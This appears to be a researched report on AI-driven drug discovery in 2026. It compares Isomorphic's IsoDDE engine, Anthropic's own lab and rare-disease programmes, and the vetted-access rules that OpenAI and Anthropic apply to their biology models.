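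Isomorphic announced IsoDDE on February 10, 2026, in a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). The report gives test results but very little about the method, and the company has released neither code nor a website where researchers can try the engine. Isomorphic published the report itself rather than in a journal, which avoided the main complaint about AlphaFold 3, that a journal had relaxed its rules for a company.

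The report covers four kinds of prediction:

- **Structure:** where a small molecule sits on a protein, and what shape the two take together.
- **Antibody interfaces:** how an antibody attaches to its target. This is hard to predict because part of the antibody, a loop known as CDR-H3, varies so much.
- **Binding strength:** how tightly a molecule holds on to its target, which helps chemists to decide which molecules to make.
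- **Binding pockets:** where on a protein a drug could attach, even if nobody has yet found a molecule that attaches there.

The table shows the main results, as given in Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Boltz-2 is a free model from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, FEP+ is a physics-based method and P2Rank is an open-source program for finding pockets.

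| Prediction | Test | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecule on a protein | Runs N' Poses, least familiar cases | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Small molecule on a protein | FoldBench | 76.0% correct | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| Antibody interface | 334 new complexes | 39% highly accurate | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Antibody interface | FoldBench | 75.6% correct | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |
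| Binding strength | FEP+ 4 | 0.85 correlation | FEP+: 0.78 |
| Binding strength | OpenFE | 0.73 correlation | FEP+: 0.72 |
| Binding strength | CASP16 | 0.75 correlation | Next best: 0.65 |
| Binding pockets | Newer structures | 0.75 score | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Hidden binding pockets | Part of the same test | 0.17 score | P2Rank: 0.10 |

Isomorphic's claim to have more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on small molecules comes from the first row. Runs N' Poses sorts its cases by how closely they resemble structures the models have trained on, and the 50% figure is for the least similar group. This group is important for new drugs because researchers often work on proteins that nobody has successfully targeted before. But the engine failed on half of these cases, and its lead was much smaller on FoldBench.

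An antibody prediction counts as highly accurate if it scores above 0.8 on DockQ, a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the predicted interface matches the real one. IsoDDE does better when it makes many attempts from different random starting points, and with 1,000 attempts it produced highly accurate predictions for 59% of the complexes. This takes more computing power, but a company working on a valuable drug could easily afford it.

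The binding-strength tests compare predictions with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Physics-based methods such as FEP+ estimate binding strength by simulating the atoms. They require expert preparation, many hours of computing and a good starting structure of the protein. IsoDDE slightly beat FEP+ on one test set and was almost level with it on another. Its bigger advantage may be practical, since Isomorphic says it is much faster and needs no experimental structure.

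The pocket score measures how well a program ranks the parts of a protein where molecules bind above the parts where they don't. IsoDDE scored well overall. It did poorly on hidden pockets, which open only when a molecule binds, but still beat P2Rank.

Isomorphic illustrates this ability with cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For about 15 years, researchers knew of one main place where drugs could attach to it. In 2026 another team's experiments revealed a hidden pocket elsewhere on the protein. IsoDDE located both pockets from cereblon's sequence alone, and when given the molecules that bind there, it placed them correctly. The result is impressive, but Isomorphic chose the example after the discovery. A list of pockets the engine predicted before anyone looked for them would be more convincing, especially if it included the predictions that proved wrong.

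Even perfect predictions of this kind would leave much of drug development undone. When AlphaFold 3 came out, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe warned that researchers with a better structure still don't know which target to choose or whether a drug will be toxic. IsoDDE fills one gap left by AlphaFold 3 by estimating binding strength, but those estimates don't solve either problem.

### Why outsiders cannot check the results

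AlQuraishi called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in a Nature article, which Scientific American reprinted as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. The results on unfamiliar molecules particularly impressed him, and he thought Isomorphic must have done something quite new to get them. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," he added.

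Jaderberg told Nature that the models were "profoundly different" from other groups' work and came from a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. The company has no plans to reveal its "secret sauce", but he hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams, presumably by showing them that such results are possible. Scientific American gives no further reason from him for the secrecy, but a fairly obvious commercial reason is that publishing the method would help competitors build the same engine.

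Other researchers object to the lack of access as much as to the missing method. AI4Science's newsletter article *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* points out that outsiders cannot verify the claims without some way to run the model. It raises the concern that other companies will now feel freer to withhold their own models and methods, and notes that Isomorphic had not reported any laboratory tests of IsoDDE's predictions.

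Another concern is data leakage, where a model has trained on its test cases or on close relatives of them. Such a model can score well partly by remembering, and will do worse on a protein unlike those it trained on. The IsoDDE report gives a cut-off date for the training data but does not list what the data contained. For this reason Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, left IsoDDE out of their comparison of programs that predict binding strength, writing that its better scores might simply reflect different training data.

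The hardest cases in Runs N' Poses should limit leakage because they differ from the structures models usually train on. But outsiders cannot confirm that they differ as much from IsoDDE's training data. Michael Schaarschmidt, the company's director of machine learning, said it uses public data, synthetic data and sources it tries to license. There is no public evidence that leakage inflated the scores, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

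Even without leakage, private data could explain part of IsoDDE's lead. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that before the report, Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to work with drug companies and perhaps gain access to their unpublished structures. The improvement would then be real, but other groups could not match it with a better algorithm alone. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. By July, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had reported antibody results close to IsoDDE's from a model that anyone can download, which gives Corso's view some support.

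Isomorphic could settle much of this without revealing its method. An independent group could send the company sequences of proteins with unpublished structures, then compare the engine's predictions with the experimental results. That would test whether the engine's scores are as good on new proteins, but not whether they come from better algorithms or better data.

### How Isomorphic earns and raises money

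Isomorphic has two lines of business. It designs molecules for drug companies, and it develops drugs of its own.

Isomorphic Labs' first two partners, Eli Lilly and Novartis, signed up in January 2024. Lilly paid $45 million upfront and agreed to pay up to $1.7 billion more if the work reaches certain milestones, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). In February 2025, Novartis added up to three more research programmes on the same terms.

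The two deals could be worth almost $3 billion in total, according to pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt*. The upfront payments come to $82.5 million, about 3% of that. Isomorphic gets most of the rest only if its molecules keep succeeding. Only about one in eight drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so Isomorphic will probably never receive most of the headline amount. The totals show that the partners would pay well for a successful drug, but the upfront payments better indicate how much they were willing to risk on the engine.

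Johnson & Johnson became the third partner in January 2026, on undisclosed financial terms. Under the agreement, Isomorphic Labs makes the predictions and designs, while Johnson & Johnson runs the experiments and develops the drugs further. The work covers several types of drug, including small molecules and biologics such as antibodies.

A deal with MSD, the American drug company also known as Merck, followed on November 19, 2026. Isomorphic Labs will design small molecules against a single cancer target, using IsoDDE and private data supplied by MSD for the project. MSD will receive the designs and handle the preclinical work, trials, manufacturing and sales, while Isomorphic keeps control of IsoDDE. Isomorphic gets an upfront payment, possible milestone payments and a share of any sales, with a larger share if it chooses to help pay for development.

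Jaderberg said the company has versions of IsoDDE for its partners that use different data from the version described in the technical report. So a partner may not be able to tell from the published scores exactly how well its own version will work.

Most of the money Isomorphic is known to have received has come from investors. It raised $600 million in its first outside round in early 2025 and $2.1 billion in a second round in May 2026, both led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. On November 17, 2026, it announced another $5 billion in a round led by Greenoaks and Sequoia, with Alphabet investing again. The three rounds total $7.7 billion, more than 90 times the upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis. The company would not disclose its valuation.

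$5 billion would cover the expected trial and review costs of about 128 average drug candidates, at the $39 million each used in the earlier valuation. Isomorphic also has to pay for staff, computing and laboratory work but, like Anthropic, it could probably afford late trials itself.

Keeping IsoDDE private costs Isomorphic much less than withholding Claude would cost Anthropic. Isomorphic has never sold general access to the engine, so it has no customers to lose, and drug companies can still pay for its designs. Its example is therefore a better argument for keeping a specialised model private than for withdrawing a general one that already earns billions.

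### Promised dates for human trials

Isomorphic's own programmes are in cancer and immune disease. The company has not named any of its drug candidates, but The Pharma Letter reports that several are in the final safety studies before human trials.

Isomorphic Labs has already missed one target for starting clinical trials. In 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who also runs Google DeepMind, said it would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. In July, Colin Murdoch, then its president, told Fortune that the company was getting ready to test drugs in people. No trial had started by the end of the year, and at Davos on January 20, 2026, Hassabis said he now expected the first trials by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*.

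The funding announcement of November 17, 2026, came about six weeks before that new deadline. It said the money would help move the first programmes towards trials, but gave no date and did not say which drug would go first. It mentioned "positive preclinical results" without publishing any data.

A delay of a year does not show that the engine works badly. Preclinical testing averages 31 months, not counting the search for a molecule, so five years from founding to first trial would not be especially slow. Jaderberg said in May that the engine had identified viable candidates with "unprecedented speed", but the company has not published the timelines needed to compare it with other drug developers.

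## Anthropic's case for running its own laboratory and drug programmes

Anthropic came to drug development after selling Claude to scientists as a general assistant, whereas Isomorphic set out to design drugs from the start. Anthropic gives two main reasons for doing some biology itself. It expects to build better tools for researchers if its own staff use them to develop drugs. It also says it can work on diseases that drug companies neglect because a treatment would earn too little. Anthropic could pursue both aims without withholding Claude from other researchers.

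### From tools to drug programmes

When Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, it presented itself as a supplier. The product connected Claude to laboratory software and databases that scientists already used. An executive told the Financial Times that the company was concentrating on tools to speed up researchers' work, according to HotNews.ro's *Un mare jucător din AI își adaptează chatbotul*. TipRanks contrasted this with Isomorphic, which was developing its own drugs. But Anthropic already had a larger aim: "eventually, to allow AI models to make these discoveries autonomously".

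In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old startup with fewer than ten people, most of whom had worked in computational biology at the drug company Genentech. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, gives the price as just over $400 million in stock, or more than $40 million a person. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* traces that figure to The Information and the journalist Eric Newcomer. Anthropic later confirmed the purchase but would not discuss the price. Coefficient was building AI models specifically for biology. Its staff also knew how to choose drug targets, decide which type of drug to make and plan a group of drug programmes, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026).

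At the launch of Claude Science on June 30, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, announced that the company would run some drug programmes itself, limited to preclinical work on neglected diseases. R&D World reports that he did not say what Anthropic would do with any promising candidates. In a demonstration at the event, Claude analysed 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and picked out 32 for further screening by computer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. The demonstration suggested how the company might look for diseases to work on. The same article reports that John Jumper, who co-developed AlphaFold, had recently left Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

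Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine in July and announced the deal on October 27. Mithril's two muscular dystrophy programmes became the first in Anthropic's pipeline, and Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, now leads Anthropic's wider drug effort, according to NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic*.

Between those two dates, Anthropic confirmed that it had a wet lab. SynBioBeta had reported in May that the company was running basic research in its own laboratories. In September, Kauderer-Abrams said in a Reuters interview, carried by NDTV, that Anthropic did some experiments in its own facilities and others with outside partners, as most biotechnology companies do. A spokesperson later said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery, and declined to elaborate. The lab and the drug programmes may therefore be largely unrelated. Outside contractors ran Mithril's experiments,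 and Anthropic has not publicly tied its own lab to any particular drug.

### Learning from its own drug programmes

Kauderer-Abrams told the scientists at the June launch that, to build the right tools for their industry, "we need to live it along with all of you". WTOP (2026) reports that Anthropic expects its own research to give it immediate feedback on Claude Science. The company already gets such feedback on coding, because its engineers write software with Claude and notice its faults. Without its own biology research, it would have to wait for customers to report problems in that field.

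Mithril's experience shows what such feedback might include. Its team examined six mistakes by Claude, at least three of which reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. In one email, Claude asked for less material in each tube than the laboratory needed, and the team corrected this before anyone filled the tubes. Two mistakes in reviewing production data went unnoticed for more than four days, according to Infobae's *Anthropic compra empresa de una sola persona que usó Claude* (2026). A biology exam would be unlikely to reveal errors like these, which arise in the routine work of organising experiments. The people who were supposed to check Claude's work also missed them, which matters to any company selling a tool that relies on human review.

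Anthropic could learn much of this without owning a drug. Its scientists worked closely with six outside organisations in 2026 and presumably saw Claude make similar mistakes in that work. But Anthropic keeps its staff from seeing customers' data, so it cannot study failures in customers' projects as freely as failures in its own.

The programmes may also help Anthropic to sell Claude. According to R&D World, the company presented them partly as a way to gain credibility with the drug companies it wants as customers for Claude Science, whose early users included Amgen and Moderna. MedCity News (2026) reports that Anthropic was also trying to rely less on its coding tools as it prepared to list its shares. If a drug programme makes Claude better or easier to sell, it could be worth running even if the drug fails. This is a stronger business reason than the value of the drugs, because a single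 candidate is worth very little compared with Anthropic's market value.

### Diseases that drug companies neglect

Anthropic's public-benefit argument goes back to Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which forecast much faster progress in biology. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* links to the essay's biology section when describing the long-term aim of speeding up discovery. The subject is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived.

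The forecast amounts to a tenfold acceleration, and SynBioBeta reports that Anthropic wants to shorten the whole process of life sciences research and development by the same factor. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis forecasts a much smaller gain, with development less than twice as fast. He also thinks the success rate could rise from 8% to 16%, which would double the number of drugs from the same candidates. Companies would also have to start many more programmes to get close to ten times as many medicines.

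Anthropic calls Mithril's way of working "Pipeline-in-a-Person", in which one person runs a programme with Claude, some advisers and hired laboratories. It plans to test this on other rare diseases, which suit the approach because their markets are too small to support a large research team. If this works, a disease might be worth studying even when its market could never support a conventional company. The Column Group, an investment firm and one of Anthropic's six partners, is setting up a company called Pleiades on a similar idea, with a small team running far more programmes than usual.

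Kauderer-Abrams also says Anthropic can pursue diseases that "otherwise wouldn't be addressed" because it is a public-benefit company, a legal form that lets it balance profit against the public good. This form permits such work but does not oblige Anthropic to do it, or to continue if the costs rise.

Mithril's main programme, on LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy, shows both the need and a gap in the argument. The disease weakens the connection between muscle fibres and the surrounding tissue. The most severely affected children typically never learn to walk, and many die young when their breathing muscles fail. Switzerland has 19 affected families, according to Technology Networks' *Gene Therapy Shows Promise for Fatal Childhood Muscle Disease*. The disease has no treatment, but a team at the University of Basel has spent several years developing a gene therapy. Mice treated immediately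 after birth developed almost normally, and mice treated at an advanced stage became stronger.

The Basel researchers say their therapy is ready for further safety testing and then human trials, but companies and investors see little profit in it because few patients have the disease and the therapy is expensive to make. In this case, industry's neglect has done the most harm after the early research, which is where Anthropic says it will stop. The company says it is not running clinical trials for now, partly because customers worry about competition. An antibody like Mithril's may be easier to manufacture than the gene therapy, but someone would still have to pay for its trials. Anthropic could easily afford them, and its argument about neglected diseases would be much stronger if it promised to fund trials that nobody else would.

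### Why training a model may need a laboratory

Anthropic has a more technical reason to do experiments, which comes from how developers train models. In mathematics and programming, a developer can give a model a huge number of problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Biology offers far fewer problems like this. A model can suggest a change to an antibody, and an expert can judge whether it looks sensible, but nobody knows whether the new antibody binds more tightly until someone makes and measures it. Kauderer-Abrams told the SynBioBeta conference that there is often "no single unambiguous source of truth that we could use as the training signal". His team has had to find other ways to turn biological data into training problems, including in areas where experts agree but cannot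 be certain they are right. An experiment can provide an answer that does not depend on expert opinion.

Researchers would use those answers in a loop. The model designs a batch of molecules and a laboratory makes them. For a protein, this means converting each design into DNA and using that DNA to produce the protein. The laboratory then measures how the molecules behave, and the results guide the next batch. Adaptyv Bio, which tested Claude's protein designs in an experiment published in August 2026, describes three layers in such a system. A general model such as Claude plans the work, specialist models predict structures and design proteins, and an automated laboratory takes the measurements. Claude Science can supply the first two layers. For example, Basecamp Research (2026) made its antibiotic-design models available through it.

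The results can improve the next batch in two ways. Researchers can give them to the model along with its next task. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it will not have the results when it works on an unrelated project. Alternatively, the developer can retrain the model on the results, so that it designs better molecules for everyone who uses it.

Customers can do the first of these themselves. Genentech's head of research, Aviv Regev, says in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* that her company is using Claude to build towards "autonomous, closed-loop discovery". But only Anthropic can change the underlying Claude model, so retraining is the better reason for a developer to have its own laboratory.

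Anthropic has not said whether it retrains Claude on its laboratory's results. In May, Kauderer-Abrams said that most of his team's effort went into training Claude in biology, and that Opus 4.6 was the first version trained extensively in it. SynBioBeta described "wet-lab feedback loops" as part of the company's strategy, and AI Magazine's *Anthropic* quotes a statement that the company believes in "tight feedback loops" from developing drugs. Either phrase could refer to training data or to scientists telling engineers what went wrong.

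Even if Anthropic retrains Claude on its laboratory results, those results will come slowly. BigHat Biosciences tested roughly 100 antibody variants a week while working with Claude, whereas a computer can check many thousands of short programs in a day. The measurements would be more useful if the findings also applied to other molecules. BigHat thinks some do, because the features that make one antibody stable or prone to clumping also affect others. A set of reliable measurements too small for training Claude could still be valuable for testing it.

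### Robots and the Model Hardware Standard

Robots could speed up the loop by making and testing molecules with less human labour. Two people familiar with Anthropic's work told Reuters that its laboratory is adopting automation, and one said the company wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with limited human intervention. Anthropic's spokesperson said human oversight remains essential for safety. Kauderer-Abrams said laboratory automation was in its "very early innings".

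Laboratory machines from different manufacturers often come with different control software, so a program that can run a robot for moving liquids may not be able to run the instrument that measures the result. In August 2026, Anthropic launched the Model Hardware Standard, which helps AI operate equipment in laboratories and other industries. A common standard could save researchers from building a new connection for every machine. PyLabRobot, an earlier academic project, dealt with related automation problems.

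Anthropic uses AI in its own laboratory and also offers the standard to drug companies, so its research here could clearly produce a tool for others. Reuters did not report how much time the standard saves or how often Claude makes mistakes when operating machines. A wrong instruction to a robot could waste samples or damage equipment, and the errors at Mithril suggest that checking each instruction quickly is not always enough.

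Laboratory robots cannot speed up patient recruitment either. An Anthropic executive said that enrolment delays hold up as many as 80% of trials (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules*). Anthropic is working on that problem by supplying Claude to ICON, a contractor that runs trials for drug companies and has about 40,200 employees.

### What the partners achieved with Claude

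Anthropic says obstacles occur throughout drug development, so it chose partner projects ranging from designing molecules to reviewing documents. The table gives the main results from October 2026, as reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*.

| Partner | Result with Claude | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| BigHat Biosciences | One antibody fragment bound more than 10 times as tightly and stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher; another clumped more than 100 times more slowly | The original fragments |
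| Divergence Labs | Three designs were better at removing the allergy antibody IgE from immune cells | A standard medicine |
| Generate Biomedicines | A genetic component was about 70% shorter, and cells made roughly 10 times as many receptors | The standard component |
| Enveda | Document review took 89% less time and found every known problem, plus some new ones | Human reviewers |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | One prompt produced an initial analysis of a trial plan | Several days of staff work, by the company's estimate |

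BigHat's improvements are large, but the comparison with the original fragments does not show how much Claude contributed. The company already had an automated laboratory and its own AI for this kind of work. In 2022, Fierce Biotech's *Amgen dons BigHat to bring AI insights to next-gen antibodies* described a system that could generate and test hundreds of antibody designs a week, improve their binding and stability, and reduce clumping. A fair test would start from the same two fragments and make the same number of variants with BigHat's usual methods.

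The Divergence result is weaker than it sounds, because three designs beat a standard medicine at a job it was not mainly meant to do. Divergence wants to pull IgE off immune cells it has already attached to, while standard medicines neutralise IgE circulating in the blood, as Inc. Russia explains. The proposed treatment also needs to bind firmly to IgE, and the company has yet to combine the two functions in one molecule. Press accounts do not report how many of Claude's designs Divergence tested, so the hit rate cannot be calculated.

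Generate was working on CAR T-cell therapy, in which doctors give patients immune cells engineered to recognise cancer. The treatment works mainly against blood cancers, and adapting it to solid tumours requires room for extra genetic instructions. Six scientists used Claude Code to look for a shorter version of one component. Cells with the best design killed cancer cells more effectively and stayed active for longer than cells with the component it would replace. This comparison is useful, but it was done only on cells in a laboratory, and it does not show whether the scientists would have found a similar design without Claude.

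Enveda provides the clearest comparison between Claude and people, since both reviewed the same documents. To judge the time saved, a reader would also need to know how many false problems Claude flagged, because someone has to check those too. Enveda also reported that a first draft of a regulatory document took four hours, compared with about three months of manual work. That probably overstates the saving, since people still have to check and correct a first draft.

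Michael Pourdehnad, who leads early clinical development at Bristol Myers Squibb, called Claude's work "a robust initial analysis", but the company has so far not shown that Claude's estimates of a trial's chances of success are accurate. The estimates could be tested quickly on finished trials, but Claude may have learned those outcomes during training. A better test would be to record its estimates for new trials and compare them with the eventual results. The companies plan to examine in 2027 whether the method improves decisions.

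Qazinform reports that Anthropic described the research as early and mostly preclinical. The projects give good reason to think that Claude can help skilled teams with several parts of drug development. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic needs to own drugs, because all five organisations got these results while keeping their own programmes.

### Mithril's mouse experiment

Mithril's LAMA2 treatment is a bispecific antibody, which attaches to two targets at once. Its two ends are meant to link the muscle to its surrounding tissue, replacing the connection that the disease weakens. Anthropic says Mithril went from the idea to promising results in mice in less than 18 months.

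In the main experiment, the researchers compared seven mice given one version of the antibody with four given a control solution. At about six weeks of age, the treated mice had almost twice the grip strength and peak triceps force of the control mice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026).

The design of the experiment makes the result hard to interpret. The researchers assigned treatment by litter instead of at random, so differences between families of mice could have affected the comparison. They also tested the treated group 126 to 161 days after the control group, and moved the colony in between. A change in housing, equipment or the way staff handled the mice could have altered the measurements. Strength doubled, which is a large effect, and these problems may not explain all of it, but 11 animals are too few to tell. Mithril's technical report recommends repeating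 the experiment with both groups at the same time, and without telling the testers which mice had received the treatment.

The claim about speed also lacks a comparison, because no matching team tried to develop the same antibody without Claude. Mithril also had more help than the phrase "one-person company" suggests. Tranbarger was its only full-time employee, but it had eight consultants and advisers, and outside laboratories did the physical work.

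Mithril's report describes Claude's work in more detail. In the week the team chose as its best recent example, Claude summarised a 341-page production report on 113 antibody constructs in under eight minutes. It recommended measuring how quickly all 113 attached to their targets. A member of the team disagreed, and Claude took under four minutes to revise the plan to cover 89 of them. Claude saved time on paperwork and planning, but a person made the scientific decision.

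Mithril intends to choose its formal drug candidates in 2027. If the candidates continue to do well, the LAMA2 treatment could be ready for human trials in late 2028, and the second programme, for alpha-dystroglycanopathy, in 2029 at the earliest. Anthropic will have to decide by then whether to run the trials itself or find another company to take over.

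## The case for supplying vetted scientists instead

OpenAI supplies scientists with models and leaves them to choose the disease and run the experiments and trials. In a July 2026 interview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea that developers should keep their best models to themselves. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, as Big Technology reported. "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing."

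Altman's reason concerns power rather than the speed of research. A company with the only copy of a much better model could decide which diseases anyone used it to study. His position also suits OpenAI's business, which is selling its models and products built on them. But OpenAI doesn't fully apply this position to biology, where many scientists can use GPT-Rosalind, but only through vetted access.

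### The fear of misuse

Developers restrict biology models because the field is dual-use. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* dates OpenAI's stronger biological safeguards to July 2025, when the company released ChatGPT agent. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology, a level at which it requires extra protection. None of the Rosalind models discussed here has reached "Critical", the level above "High".

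Anthropic reached a similar judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1, its restricted model of late summer 2026. The company's tests included attempts by experts to misuse the model and an exercise comparing it with human specialists. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessor but still below the next risk level in the company's safety policy, yet it kept the restrictions on research biology.

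There is some evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. In September 2026 Anthropic reported examples of use that could have contributed to the development of biological weapons. The Reuters account in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme* adds that the finding met some scepticism. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* says that Anthropic had stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential weapons. The claim that the use "could have contributed" is much weaker and safer to rely on. But if any of these users were working scientists, that would be a problem for vetted access, because a scientific job helps an applicant pass the checks.

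### GPT-Rosalind and the checks on its users

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, for business customers in the United States. It was free during the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. The drug companies Amgen and Moderna were among the first customers.

In one early test, OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind with 57 past scores from human experts, using unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. OpenAI reported that the best of ten attempts by the model beat more than 95% of the experts at predicting what a sequence would do, and about 84% at designing new ones. If the experts had only one attempt each, using the model's best of ten overstates how well it did against them.

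A new version followed in June, trained from the general model GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026) compares the two on the company's own tests:

| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Analysis of genetic data (GeneBench) | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Changes to real laboratory procedures (LabWorkBench) | 63.2% | 55.8% |

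Only the gain in laboratory work is large. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's research lead for life sciences, told Buntz that the company's biology workflows would also run well with GPT-5.5. She said outside experts had written the marking criteria, but GPT-5.5, one of the models being compared, did the marking.

More importantly, the two models differ in what they will answer. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI still trained it to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's general models have automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer as the model writes it, but OpenAI chose not to run them on GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

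OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind-5.5 mainly because the model has fewer safeguards, so OpenAI relies on checking the users instead. The reason was not that it had more knowledge of dangerous biology than any other model. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer, did better on tests of virology and of knowledge related to biological threats.

To qualify, an organisation must show that it does legitimate life sciences research with a public benefit, has a credible use for the model, and can supervise the work and control who uses the model. OpenAI also verifies that a non-government applicant is a real business and screens it for legal compliance. An approved customer must give access only to staff who need it, revoke it when they no longer do, and guard against misuse by insiders.

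After approving a customer, OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work, hacking or research outside the approved purpose. It uses automated classifiers, patterns across an account or organisation, information from the customer and sometimes specialist review. It can demand changes, narrow the customer's access or withdraw it.

Without real-time blocking, a user who deceived OpenAI might get a harmful answer before anyone noticed. The system therefore depends on a good first check and on users knowing that OpenAI can trace their requests to them. That knowledge should deter a scientist with a career to lose much more than it deters somebody using a stolen account.

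OpenAI offers something similar for its general models. Its *Life science research special access program* describes a less restricted version for selected institutions and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing useful work.

### Free access for biodefence

On May 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which applies Altman's argument to defense against epidemics and biological attacks. By that argument, if capable models make biological threats worse, the people who detect and respond to them should have the models too. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* lists trusted access for defenders as the first of five parts of OpenAI's plan.

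OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* pays for approved groups to use GPT-Rosalind through its API. It invites proposals on subjects including disease modelling, surveillance and medical countermeasures. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA and wants to catch dangerous ones even when the design is new. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to help screen altered enzymes. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, has access for its work on epidemics.

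OpenAI separately opened access to selected American government bodies and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. It would make little sense for OpenAI to do this work alone, because a public health agency needs to run its own warning system and a company that sells DNA has to screen its own orders. But the launch announcement describes plans, and only results will show whether defenders gain more from the model than they could from one on general sale.

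### One Claude model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic does not train a separate model for biologists. Anyone can pay to use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which permits more work in cybersecurity and biology.

When a Fable 5.1 user asks for help with life sciences research, the safeguards send the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models, which are generally less capable. Anthropic has tried to reduce unnecessary interventions. By the launch of Fable 5.1, around the end of August 2026, the safeguards intervened in harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than they had when Fable 5 came out, but they still redirected requests for help with professional research.

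This restriction was odd because Anthropic had promoted the product for drug research. When it introduced Fable 5 in June, the company claimed the model could speed up some parts of drug design tenfold, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. But later that summer, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that Fable would continue to block professional work in biology and drug development, and that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use Opus for now.

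Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5.1 to design protein binders and to make seven open-source biology models run up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic planned to release the latter work for anyone to use. But for part of 2026, the company was using a strong biology model that almost no outside biologist could use. Its stated reason was safety, but the effect on outsiders was the same as if it had withheld the model to get ahead of them.

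Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, gives a rough measure of what they lost. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The test covers more than biology, and Opus handled the biology tasks that Fable's safeguards intercepted, so the unrestricted model might have scored a little higher. The gap was much smaller on a protein-binder test in November, where Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%.

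The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, relaxes the restriction for approved researchers. They get safeguards suited to professional research, while the protections in other fields stay in place. The program had enrolled its first participants by the launch of Mythos 5.1, which was then available only to a set of American organisations. By November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply for access, as described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

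By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This condition is unattractive to drug companies, whose prompts may contain unpublished molecules or trial plans. To address this, Anthropic began phasing in a system in the autumn that runs the monitoring on data in the customer's own storage.

### The rules at the end of 2026

OpenAI ended GPT-Rosalind's preview in September and now approves organisations at two levels, Research and Discovery. Passing the Discovery review does not give an organisation access to Research. The table lists the main options under OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms.

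| Access | Who can use it | What they get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass the stricter review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a smaller group, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Internal work only |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations approved for everyday research | The older Rosalind 5.5 model | Internal work only; closer monitoring than Research |
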